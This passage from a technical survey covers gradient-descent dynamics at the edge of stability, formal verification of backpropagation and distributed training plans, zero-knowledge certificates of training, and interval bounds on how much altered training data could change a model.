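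A loss with two parameters shows how training can recover. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions the example f(x, y) = yx²/2 − εy, where ε is a small positive number. The curvature in the direction of x is y. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, one step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − 0.3y)x and y → y + 0.003 − 0.15x².

While x is tiny, y rises by about 0.003 per step. Once y exceeds 2/0.3 = 6.67, every step flips the sign of x and makes it larger. When x grows beyond 0.141 in either direction, the term 0.15x² exceeds 0.003 and y starts to fall. Once y drops below 6.67, x shrinks again. The swings in x reduce the curvature that caused them, which is called self-stabilization.

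In a real network, a swing of size x along the sharpest direction adds roughly (x²/2)∇S to the gradient, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent therefore lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used this effect to describe the average path of training. Their central flow is a smooth curve with the equation

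dx/dt = −η(∇f(x) + (σ²/2)∇S(x)),

where x now stands for all the parameters and σ² for the average squared swing. They did not try to calculate the individual swings. They chose the one value of σ² that holds the sharpness at 2/η, which is −2⟨∇S, ∇f⟩/‖∇S‖². In the two-parameter example this is 2ε = 0.02. It corresponds to a swing of 0.141, exactly where y stops rising.

The central flow stayed close to the path of gradient descent on a range of practical networks. It also predicted the average size of the swings for an image-classifying Transformer. The loss along the flow never rises, which explains how training can make steady progress while the measured loss jumps up and down. But Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the flow by informal reasoning and justified it by experiment. It covers only training with exact gradients and does not explain progressive sharpening.

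Several models from 2026 add detail. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the swings its own equation. It reproduces the way the sharpness overshoots the threshold when it first arrives there, whereas the central flow simply holds it at the threshold. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive two such models from a function of two points,

A(x, x′) = f(x) + f(x′) − ‖x − x′‖²/(2η).

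Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero gives x′ = x − η∇f(x), and setting its derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives x = x′ − η∇f(x′). Both derivatives are zero exactly when gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. In the example, it alternates between x = 0.141 and x = −0.141 at y = 6.67. Regis and Chewi extended the models to momentum, Adam and AdamW, and the extended models also tracked training in their experiments.

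Some of these descriptions are more rigorously established than others. Berthier obtains the central flow as the limit of gradient descent in an ever steeper valley, but the method does not bound the error, so Berthier calls each result "a conjecture with strong supporting evidence". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, rigorously analyze a simple function they constructed. Damian, Nichani and Lee proved a more general result in 2023. According to Cohen, Damian and colleagues, it shows that under certain conditions gradient descent behaves as if it were confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. None of these results proves that a practical network will stabilize.

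### Adam and language models

Developers usually train language models with AdamW on sampled batches of text, so theorems about plain SGD do not cover these runs. The stability limit also differs because Adam rescales each parameter's step, so the relevant quantity is the sharpness after the same rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for this rescaled sharpness as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). For the common setting β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η, nineteen times the threshold for gradient descent. But *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs in which the rescaled sharpness stayed well above its threshold, particularly with β₁ = 0. This is probably because the gradient sometimes has only a small component along the directions of greatest curvature, so the optimizer hardly moves along them.

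In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and added a parabola to cancel any negative curvature. They then simulated training on this loss with step sizes above and below the real one. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at step sizes up to about the real one and diverged just above it, so training was at the edge of stability at those checkpoints.

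Not every run was at the edge of stability. With small enough batches, the simulations stayed bounded at every step size tested after the early phase of training. Reducing the step size could also move a run away from the edge, and after a large enough reduction the run did not return. Some runs with a step size about ten times the estimated limit still trained, but ended with a higher loss.

### Convexity

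Cai and colleagues observed negative curvature throughout their experiments, so the loss was not convex. After the first phase of training, the negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the greatest positive curvature. Even weak negative curvature makes the quadratic approximation unusable over many steps. If the curvature in some direction is −0.1 and the step size is 0.1, the approximation predicts that each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1.01, or by about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. A smaller step size only delays this growth. In real training, the curvature changes as the parameters move, and training stays stable.

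A loss that is not convex may still satisfy the inequality that convex proofs use. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested this by computing

Σ⟨∇f(x_t), x_t − x⋆⟩ / Σ(f(x_t) − f(x⋆)),

with the end point of an earlier run as x⋆. For a convex loss, this ratio is at least 1. A ratio of 0.1 would still give a convergence guarantee, though one ten times weaker. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed above 0.5 with both optimizers they tried. For the language model BERT it stayed above 0.1, but for GPT-2 it was negative, so the convex argument fails there altogether.

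They also tested the idea behind the descent inequality by checking whether each update still points downhill where it ends. In almost every experiment with a deep network, the updates on average pointed uphill at their end points. The loss can still fall during such an update. For example, on the loss x²/2, a gradient step with step size 1.5 moves x from 4 to −2 and lowers the loss from 8 to 2, although at −2 the loss is already rising in the direction of travel. The measurements suggest that the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley, as they do at the edge of stability.

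One identity that Tran and colleagues tested needs neither convexity nor a smoothness constant. Suppose a program multiplies each planned update Δ by a random number s from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then gives

E[f(x + sΔ) − f(x)] = E⟨∇f(x + sΔ), Δ⟩.

The slope at the end point exactly predicts the average change in the loss. When GPT-2 was trained this way, the accumulated slopes closely matched the actual change in the loss. The identity does not guarantee that the loss will fall, but it shows that a theorem about training can hold without a global condition on curvature.

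### Noise, samples and step sizes

Many theorems about SGD assume that the variance of the gradient noise stays below a fixed limit. Patel and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly in Poisson regression, a standard statistical model for counts. In their example, the data are pairs of independent random counts Z and Y, each with mean 1, and the model predicts Y as e^{θZ}. The gradient estimate from one pair is Z(e^{θZ} − Y). At θ = 0 its variance is 2. At θ = 2 the average loss is only about 593, but the variance is about 6 · 10²⁶, because rare large values of Z produce enormous gradients. Weissmann's version of the convergence theorem allows the variance to grow in proportion to the excess loss, but this example violates that condition too.

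Patel and colleagues replaced the global conditions with local ones. Their theorem requires only that the smoothness constant and the noise are finite within every bounded region. With suitably shrinking step sizes, SGD's parameters then almost surely either converge to a point with zero gradient or diverge. Under one further technical condition, the loss settles at a finite value even if the parameters diverge. The theorem is too general to give a rate of convergence. Patel and colleagues point out that for any proposed rate, someone could construct a loss, a noise distribution and a starting point that violate it.

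Whether samples are independent depends partly on how the program draws them. Many programs shuffle the dataset and use every example once before starting again. If the data are the numbers 1 and −1, the first draw then determines the second, so the second gradient estimate is not correct on average given the first draw. A single pass avoids this problem if every example is a fresh independent draw, but real text comes in documents and collections, so the examples may not be independent. Tran and colleagues found that GPT-2, trained on the Pile text collection, was the only deep network in their experiments whose updates still pointed downhill at their end points on average. When they shuffled the data, the updates pointed uphill on average. Shuffling would have made no systematic difference if the samples had been independent.

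The Robbins–Monro conditions on step sizes concern infinite sums, so a finite run neither meets nor violates them. In practice, the step size usually rises, may stay constant for a while, and then falls. Cai and colleagues mostly used 4 per cent of each run for the rise and 20 per cent for the fall. The rate theorems for a fixed number of steps cover such schedules, but only if every step size is at most 1/L.

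Shrinking the step size does not necessarily make this condition easier to meet, because the sharpness may rise in response. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, looked for this effect in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints. Its developers raised the step size for 2,000 steps and lowered it for the rest of training. A measure of curvature along the optimizer's path fell quickly, then rose until the end.

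### Very wide networks

Researchers can prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough. For the squared loss, let r be the list of the network's errors on its n training examples. With infinitesimally small steps, the errors follow

dr/dt = −Θr,

where Θ is an n × n matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how strongly training on one example changes the output on another. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ always stays above some c > 0, the loss falls at least as fast as e^{−2ct}. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition from the theory of gradient descent, with μ = c and a minimum loss of zero.

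Θ changes less during training when the network is wider. In the standard setup, the output is a sum over m hidden neurons, each scaled by 1/√m. When m is very large, the network can fit the data by changing each neuron only slightly. Θ therefore hardly changes, and the network trains almost like a linear model.

*Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling* (Caron, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit formula for a width sufficient for convergence. Its fastest-growing term is proportional to n⁴ and is larger when Θ has a small eigenvalue. For 100 examples with labels ±1, tanh activation and a success probability of 90 per cent, the theorem requires about 19 trillion hidden neurons, even for the most favourable data its assumptions allow. This number reflects the method of proof, and far narrower networks may also converge.

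The very wide limit also leaves out the learning of new features from data, which is much of what makes neural networks useful. The hidden neurons barely move, so they keep the features that their random starting values gave them. Specialists call this lazy training. Progressive sharpening, the main obstacle to the smoothness argument, also disappears in the limit.

Caron and colleagues partly overcome the first limitation by giving some neurons much more weight in the output than others. Θ is then the sum of two matrices. One hardly changes and keeps Θ's smallest eigenvalue away from zero. The other can change freely as the network learns features, but it cannot lower that eigenvalue because it is positive semidefinite. The loss still converges to zero. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, which are much simpler than language models.

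### Limits from complexity theory

Complexity theory limits what any training theorem can guarantee for all losses. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved in 2021 that finding the points where gradient descent stops on a bounded region is at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD ∩ PLS, even with only two parameters. Researchers believe that some problems in this class have no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of precision. The small-gradient theorem is consistent with this, since the number of steps quadruples with each additional binary digit and grows about a millionfold with ten. Practitioners rarely need such precision, so the result is little obstacle to them.

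Reaching the best possible loss is harder still. Also in 2021, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that deciding whether any choice of parameters brings a given network's training error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. So unless widely believed conjectures are false, no theorem can guarantee that gradient descent quickly finds the best parameters for every network and dataset.

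Both hardness proofs use specially constructed training problems that encode other hard problems, so they do not imply that ordinary networks are hard to train on ordinary data. The theorems about very wide networks show that extra parameters can make fitting the data easy. A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that excludes the hard cases.

### What a run can check

TorchLean's documentation defends conditional theorems on the grounds that a loss curve cannot establish convexity, smoothness or a safe step size. When a theorem states these conditions, people know what to measure. Cohen and colleagues, for example, discovered the edge of stability by comparing the sharpness with the limit from the classical analysis.

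Some conditions take little computation to check during training. The code specifies the optimizer and the step sizes. To measure curvature along the current update, Kalra and colleagues double or halve the step size until they find where the loss begins to rise, then narrow down the value. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Computing the full sharpness can take hundreds of iterations, and it requires second derivatives, which some of the fast code used to train language models does not support.

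Curvature along the gradient takes little compute to measure, but it can miss instability in other directions. The earlier quadratic loss ½(x₁² + 10x₂²) has a sharpness of 10 and a step-size limit of 0.2. At the point (10, 1), the curvature along the gradient is only 5.5, and a single step of size 0.3 lowers the loss from 55 to 44.5, but repeated steps of that size would eventually make the run diverge.

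Measurements can disprove a global condition but not confirm it. One direction of negative curvature disproves convexity, and the gradients at any two points give a lower bound on the smoothness constant L. But no finite number of measurements gives an upper bound on L for all parameter values, or on the noise at points the run has not visited. Computing the convexity ratio requires the end point of an earlier run, and a good ratio in that run does not guarantee a good one in the next.

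A convergence theorem is useful mainly for predicting future steps, since a user can measure the loss for steps already taken. But the edge of stability shows that the curvature can change a great deal before those future steps happen. Proving a limit on curvature in advance requires an argument about the particular network and the region its parameters can reach. The sampling procedure and the update rule are parts of a program, however, so people can try to prove before training starts that they meet a theorem's conditions.

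## Can the software that runs the training be proved correct?

The convergence theorems assume that each step uses the gradient of the loss, or an estimate that is correct on average. In a real run, a program computes that gradient for up to billions of parameters, in rounded arithmetic and usually on many processors. Researchers have proved some parts of this process correct, but others have only been tested or are assumed to be correct.

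### Backpropagation

Nearly all training software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through a graph of simple operations. Take the tiny network from the previous section, with the loss (ab − 1)²/2. A program can compute this loss with three nodes:

u = ab, r = u − 1, ℓ = r²/2.

At a = 2 and b = 3, the forward pass gives u = 6, r = 5 and ℓ = 12.5. The backward pass starts at ℓ and works out how fast ℓ changes with each earlier value. The slope of r²/2 is r, so ℓ changes 5 times as fast as r. Since r changes as fast as u, the slope for u is also 5. The product ab changes 3 times as fast as a and twice as fast as b, so the gradient is 5 · 3 = 15 for a and 5 · 2 = 10 for b. Each node needs only a rule for its own slope, and a single backward pass gives the slopes for all parameters.

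If a value feeds into the loss in several ways, the program has to add up the contributions to its gradient. Suppose a and b are the same parameter w = 2. Then u = 4 and r = 3, each use of w contributes 3 · 2 = 6, and the gradient is 12. A faulty program that overwrites the first contribution with the second returns 6. In this example it always returns half the true gradient, which has the same effect as halving the step size. The loss would still fall, so nobody would notice the bug from the loss curve.

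Let D(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives, at the input x, of the function that a graph computes, with one row per output and one column per input. The gradient code is correct if, for every graph, every x and every list s of weights on the outputs, it returns D(x)ᵀs. A loss has only one output, so with s = 1 this is the gradient. The proof goes through the graph node by node, showing that if each node's derivative rule is correct and the program adds up the contributions correctly, the final result is correct.

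### Certigrad

Certigrad, the 2017 system that Selsam and colleagues wrote in an early version of Lean, also covers graphs with random nodes. Suppose a node draws z from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A program that treats the drawn z as a constant returns 0. If the program instead writes z as θ + ε, where the noise ε doesn't depend on θ, it returns 2(θ + ε), which averages 2θ. Selsam and colleagues proved this rewriting valid.

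Selsam and colleagues' main theorem states that the sampled gradients are correct on average. It requires that the graph is well formed, that the relevant derivatives and integrals exist, and that taking the gradient of an integral gives the same result as integrating the gradient. They discovered some of these conditions only when they could not complete the proof without them. They also wrote a tactic that proves that the conditions hold for a particular model, because the theorem gives no guarantee for a model that violates them.

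Selsam and colleagues assumed the standard properties of real numbers, integrals and gradients as axioms instead of constructing these objects. This saved a great deal of work but risked introducing a contradiction. For example, the axiom x/x = 1 looks harmless, but without the condition x ≠ 0 it is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Their first draft deliberately left out conditions about integrals. Adding these later gave the theorem two more conditions but required no change to the program. By then, the proof had exposed two errors in the short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

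Certigrad's developers tested its speed by training a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into random codes and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, Google's training library, and each pass through the data took 7 per cent longer. Certigrad was nearly as fast because most of the training time goes into multiplying matrices, which it left to Eigen, an outside library that its theorem does not cover.

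### From the graph to the GPU

A proof about a model may not apply to the version that runs. Developers usually write a model in one framework, export it to another format for analysis, and run it with separately optimized code. Each conversion can change details such as how the program pads an image. In TorchLean, George and colleagues use one graph, with one definition of each operation, to run a model, differentiate it and calculate bounds on its outputs. The graph's values can be real numbers for proofs, 32-bit floating-point numbers for execution, or intervals.

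George and colleagues proved in Lean that backpropagation returns D(x)ᵀs for any graph over the real numbers whose operations all have correct derivative rules. Anyone adding an operation has to prove only its own rule, because the theorem covers every way of combining operations. The size of each matrix is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that multiplies matrices with mismatched sizes.

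For speed, TorchLean can call GPU kernels, which are small, highly optimized programs for graphics processors, unrelated to Lean's kernel. There are no Lean proofs about these programs. Each is supposed to match a formally defined operation under stated conditions, such as the data layout and the order of addition. If developers have only tested the match, TorchLean records it as an assumption. Avoiding such assumptions takes much more computing time. In one experiment, part of the search for a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's own bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long.

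*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book with accompanying code, addresses another weak point, the program that generates GPU code. Even with a correct formula for the gradient, a generator might produce code that multiplies by a matrix W where the formula requires the transpose of W. If W is square, the sizes match and the generated code runs without an error.

The project stores the backward pass as a data structure in Lean and proves that the structure's meaning is the exact derivative over the real numbers. A printer then turns each element of the structure into one instruction of StableHLO, a language for describing such computations. Nobody writes the printed code separately, so it matches the structure by construction. The printed code covers complete training steps for two image models, ViT-Tiny and ConvNeXt-T.

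Three assumptions remain unproved: that the printed text means what the printer's author intended, that the compiler translates it correctly, and that the GPU's arithmetic is close enough to exact arithmetic. The project tests them by comparing its results with those of independent software. For a small digit-recognition network, the losses on the first step agreed to about 2 parts in 10 million. Such a test can catch a compiler bug that no proof about the data structure would reveal, but it covers only the inputs tested.

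### Kinks

ReLU, a very common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and at 0 it has no slope. Programs return a fixed value there, usually 0. This choice can make the result wrong even where the function as a whole is smooth. The expression

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals x for every x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, a program that uses 0 for the slope of ReLU returns 0, and one that uses 1 returns 2.

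George and colleagues therefore prove a separate version of their theorem for single points, on the condition that no operation is evaluated at a kink. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* makes the same restriction. The excluded points have measure zero, so a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. But a real program can reach them, for example when a neuron's inputs are all 0 and its bias is still at the common starting value of 0.

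Mathlib assigns the derivative 0 to any function at a point where no derivative exists. Some of the theorems in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, including the general one for ReLU, define the backward pass as Mathlib's derivative. These theorems therefore hold by definition at every point and don't establish anything about the rule the GPU uses. The theorems with the condition about kinks are informative because they compare that rule with the true derivative.

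### Rounding

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Between 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 33,554,432 (2²⁵), the format can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. But a program that adds the two 1s together first and then adds 16,777,216 gets 16,777,218. Two correct implementations of the same sum can therefore return different results because they add the numbers in a different order.

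When many processors share a calculation, the order of addition depends on how the work is divided among them. *AutoParallel* (2026), which presents a tool for dividing the work automatically, includes a test with the language model Llama 3 8B on 32 GPUs. Two runs used the same training program, starting parameters and data, but divided the work differently. Their losses differed by an average of 0.82 per cent over the last 100 of 1,000 steps. A comparison of loss curves could therefore easily miss a bug with a smaller effect. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) defines a distributed run as correct if it makes the same updates as a single device, apart from differences due to the order of addition, but it sets no limit on the size of those differences.

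Proofs can limit the rounding error in training. Lean's kernel cannot reason about Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues defined 32-bit arithmetic from scratch, a definition that Eric Vergo's digit network lacked. They proved that each basic operation returns the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* then bounds the total rounding error of a training step for a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The bounds hold for every order of addition, assuming that each rounding changes a number by at most one part in 2²⁴.

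| Rounding error in | Proved bound | Measured in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output scores | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
| The signal that starts the backward pass | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| One update of the last layer's weights | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The weights in this run never exceeded 0.6, so the last bound allows an error twice as large as any weight. The bounds are loose because they assume that every rounding error has the worst possible size and direction, and that each layer amplifies the errors by the maximum amount.

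Rounding can also push a neuron's input across 0, where the slope of ReLU switches between 0 and 1. The theorems rule this out by requiring each input to be farther from 0 than its rounding error. In the training run, none of 29.5 million inputs crossed 0. Another theorem states that a step with a slightly inaccurate gradient still lowers the loss, but the project has proved the smoothness this requires only for a linear classifier. This is a small part of the theory GasStationManager hoped for, which would show that the optimizer tolerates rounding as it tolerates noise.

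Large models often train in lower-precision formats such as bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits instead of 24. The general theorems in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* allow any relative rounding error, but bfloat16's is 65,536 times as large, so the bounds would grow by at least that factor.

In bfloat16, rounding can stop most of a model from learning. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If the optimizer changes a weight of 0.01 by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value, and the same happens at the next step. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case with this step size in which 92 per cent of the sampled weights that a step should have changed stayed the same, although the loss looked normal. A theorem that assumes exact arithmetic could hold for this program without revealing the problem.

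### Dividing the work among thousands of processors

Developers divide the training of a large model among processors in several ways at once, giving them different examples, different layers, or different parts of the same matrix. Suppose two processors share the calculation 1 · 3 + 2 · 4 = 11. The first computes 3 and the second computes 8, and they must then exchange and add their results. If the plan for dividing the work omits this exchange, each processor continues with a wrong number and the program doesn't crash.

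Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that three major training frameworks each had between 25 and 28 bugs specific to dividing the work across devices. Their system, TrainVerify, proves that a plan for dividing the work is equivalent to the original model. It starts from two graphs of a complete training step, including the backward pass and the update. One graph is for training on a single imaginary device, and the other is for the divided version. A record called the lineage links each matrix in the first graph to its pieces in the second and specifies whether the pieces must be joined or added.

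TrainVerify then replaces all numbers with symbols that stand for arbitrary real numbers, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the two graphs always give the same results. In the small example, the solver would have to prove that the combined result equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for all values of the four symbols. If the results can differ, TrainVerify outputs a case where they do. Because the symbols represent exact values, small rounding differences cannot hide a bug.

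No solver could handle hundreds of billions of symbols, so TrainVerify shrinks the problem first. Every entry of a matrix product uses the same formula, so there is no need to check millions of them. In a step that Lu and colleagues call shape reduction, the system finds the smallest matrices that preserve the plan's structure. Sizes that have to match must still match, and a sum must keep at least two terms so that there is an addition to check.

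Two theorems justify this step. The first is that if two ways of combining numbers, such as two ways of adding them up, agree on every pair, they agree on lists of any length. The second is that if two graphs built from the standard operations of language models always agree on one entry of the output, they agree on all entries, because these operations apply the same formula at regularly spaced positions. Operations that don't fit this pattern, such as looking up a word in a table, need separate treatment.

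A model with more than a hundred layers would still produce formulas too long for the solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs agree and proves that the outputs agree, so the results combine into a proof for the whole model. It can check several stages in parallel.

On a single server, TrainVerify took 47 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs. A plan for training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 GPUs took 31 hours. That plan only approximated the one DeepSeek used, because the training framework did not support the original. A plan for Llama 3 8B took half an hour. Verification time hardly depends on the size of the matrices, but it grows with the number of layers and the number of pieces.

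Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for Llama 3 8B, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It found new bugs as well. In one, a plan divided a text among processors but did not divide the information about word positions, so each processor treated its part as the beginning of a text.

The proof covers the plan but not the software that carries it out. TrainVerify assumes that the GPU kernels and communication libraries do what the plan specifies, and it represents the optimizer only as a simple update on each device. It does not check for memory management errors. It requires a framework that produces an explicit graph, so it cannot be used directly with Megatron-LM, one of the three frameworks in the bug study. Users can also allow deliberate approximations. For example, models like DeepSeek-V3 send each word to a few of many specialized subnetworks, and developers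 often restrict the choice to some of the machines to reduce communication. If the user allows this, TrainVerify checks a version of the plan without the restriction. Above all, TrainVerify defines correct behaviour as whatever the single-device model does, so it cannot detect mistakes in that model.

### Faster checks and broader tests

In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticize TrainVerify for its running time and for needing lineage that many frameworks don't keep. Their system, Scalify, uses rewriting rules instead of a solver for most of the verification. One rule relates a matrix product to the sum of partial products on different processors. Scalify applies the rules to both graphs and groups all expressions that they prove equal. If the two outputs are in the same group, the graphs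 are equivalent. If not, the graphs may still be equivalent for reasons the rules don't cover.

Scalify checked Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor, partly because it reuses its results for identical layers. It also found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks. But the graphs it checked were for running the model, without a backward pass or an update, and they divided the work among 32 processor cores instead of thousands of GPUs. The two systems' times are therefore not directly comparable.

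*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two implementations of the same model in different frameworks, again without the training step. The system runs both implementations on the same input, looks for intermediate results that match, and proposes rules that would explain the matches. It proves some of the rules with a solver. For GPU kernels that it cannot analyse internally, it only tests the rules on random inputs, so an equivalence that relies on one of these tested rules is well supported but not proved. The system found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems, which the developers confirmed.

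Plumbline, a system by Wen and colleagues, uses only tests but checks much more of the training process. Amazon uses it to examine new models before teams train them. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks. Thirty-two were silent, meaning that training continued without reporting an error.

One of its tests runs a single training step on the first layers of a model and compares the gradients with those from the model's original implementation. To allow for rounding, Wen and colleagues measure how much the gradients differ between two identical runs and how much the original implementation's gradients change at lower precision. The test fails if the gradients differ by more than four times the larger of these values. The ratio of the gradient difference to the larger value reached 3.44 in steps without a known defect and was at least 4.35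 in the defective steps that failed. A bug that changes the gradients by less than the threshold would pass.

TrainVerify can rule out some of these kinds of problems. In one model, for example, some weights received eight times their proper gradient because eight processors summed gradients that they had already summed. But 27 of the 61 problems arose in preparing the data, resuming a run, or converting saved parameters, and a plan for one training step includes none of these stages. In one case, the program left out the mark at the end of each reply when it calculated the loss, so the model did not learn when to stop. In another, it loaded some matrices transposed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

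Wen and colleagues also point out that comparing two versions of a program can miss a mistake in the code for a new model if both versions share that code. They therefore take their reference for the model from its official release.

### Evidence that the program was run

A proof that a program is correct doesn't show that anyone ran it. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer could skip part of the data, and the customer would see only the result. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence of what was run. The company publishes short fingerprints of its data and parameters, then a certificate that a stated computation on the data and parameters gave a stated result, without revealing them. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system that takes less than a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extends such proofs to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning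 that trains a small add-on to a fixed language model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a system called Kaizen combines the proofs for many steps into a single short one. These certificates show only that the company ran the program it declared, so they are still valid if that program has a bug.

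Proving a whole training run of a large language model is impractical, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying the result instead. The company that trained the model first commits to the final parameters. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves the model's loss on them. In the prototype, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the certificate doesn't cover how the company arrived at the parameters.

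## Can the outcome of one particular training run be bounded?

The convergence theorems hold for whole classes of losses, and the proofs about training software hold for any data the program receives. A guarantee can also be about a single run, with its own model, data, batch order and step size. Such a guarantee might bound how far the final parameters could have moved if someone had altered, removed or replaced a few training examples.

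The changes may come from an attack (data poisoning), honest mistakes in the labels, or requests that a company delete people's records. Retraining the model on every dataset the changes allow is impractical, because there are about 79 million ways to flip up to five labels in a dataset of 100 examples with yes-or-no labels, and infinitely many ways to alter a label that can take any value in a range. Researchers therefore compute an enclosure that is certain to contain every possible result.

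### The reachable set

A run on the dataset D produces the parameters M(D), and the allowed changes could turn D into any dataset in the set T(D). The reachable set is the set of all M(D′) for D′ in T(D). If every point in an enclosure around this set has some property, no allowed change to the data could have produced a model without that property.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name for computing such enclosures. Up to n training examples can be shifted by a limited amount, removed, or replaced with arbitrary new ones. The starting parameters, the order of the examples and the step sizes stay fixed, so each guarantee holds for one random seed. Another seed may lead to quite different parameters, which the enclosure may not contain.

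In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) developed a similar method. They explain that the problem is harder than bounding a finished network's answers over a range of inputs, because an attacker can change many training examples at once and the calculation has to follow the effects through every forward and backward pass of the run.

### One step with intervals

Abstract Gradient Training carries out ordinary training with intervals in place of numbers. At every step, it keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and these limits together form a box. The two limits for each parameter are equal at the start.

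For each example in the batch, the program first works forwards through the network to compute limits on its outputs that hold for all parameters in the box and all allowed changes to that example. It then works backwards to bound the example's gradient. If a ReLU neuron's input could be positive or negative, for instance, its slope could be 0 or 1, so the program uses the interval from 0 to 1.

Next, the program bounds the average gradient of the batch under the worst n changes, since letting every example change would give too wide a range. The calculation depends on the type of change. If examples can only shift by a limited amount, the program adds the n largest possible effects to the sum of the gradients. For removals and replacements, suppose a batch of four examples has the gradients −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for some parameter, with an average of 0.1. If one example can be removed,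 the average is highest without −0.3, at 0.233, and lowest without 0.4, at 0.

An arbitrary new example could have a gradient of any size, so the effect of replacing an example can be bounded only if the training program clips each gradient to a fixed range. If the program clips gradients to between −0.5 and 0.5, the highest possible average is 0.3, when 0.5 replaces −0.3, and the lowest is −0.125, when −0.5 replaces 0.4.

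Finally, the program multiplies the interval for the average gradient by the step size and subtracts the product from the box, which gives the box for the next step.

These limits are sound but loose. The program finds the worst change for each parameter separately, although there may be no single change that is worst for all of them. It also allows n changes in every batch, even if the attacker can change only n examples in the whole dataset.

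After the last training step, the program uses the final box to compute limits on the model's outputs for a test input. If the same class scores highest everywhere within these limits, no allowed change to the training data could have altered the prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which this holds and the prediction is correct.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is also its prediction for every input. The training labels are 1 and 3, and the loss is the average of (θ − y)²/2 over the two labels y. The gradient is θ − a, where a is the average label. Training starts at θ = 0 with step size 0.5. Somebody may have changed one label by up to 0.2, so a lies between 1.9 and 2.1.

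For a given a, each step replaces θ with 0.5θ + 0.5a, so θ equals 0.5a, 0.75a and 0.875a after the first three steps. These values give the true ranges in the table. Interval arithmetic gives the same range only for the first step.

| Step | True range | Width | Interval arithmetic | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.425 to 1.575 | 0.15 | 1.375 to 1.625 | 0.25 |
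| 3 | 1.6625 to 1.8375 | 0.175 | 1.5125 to 1.9875 | 0.475 |

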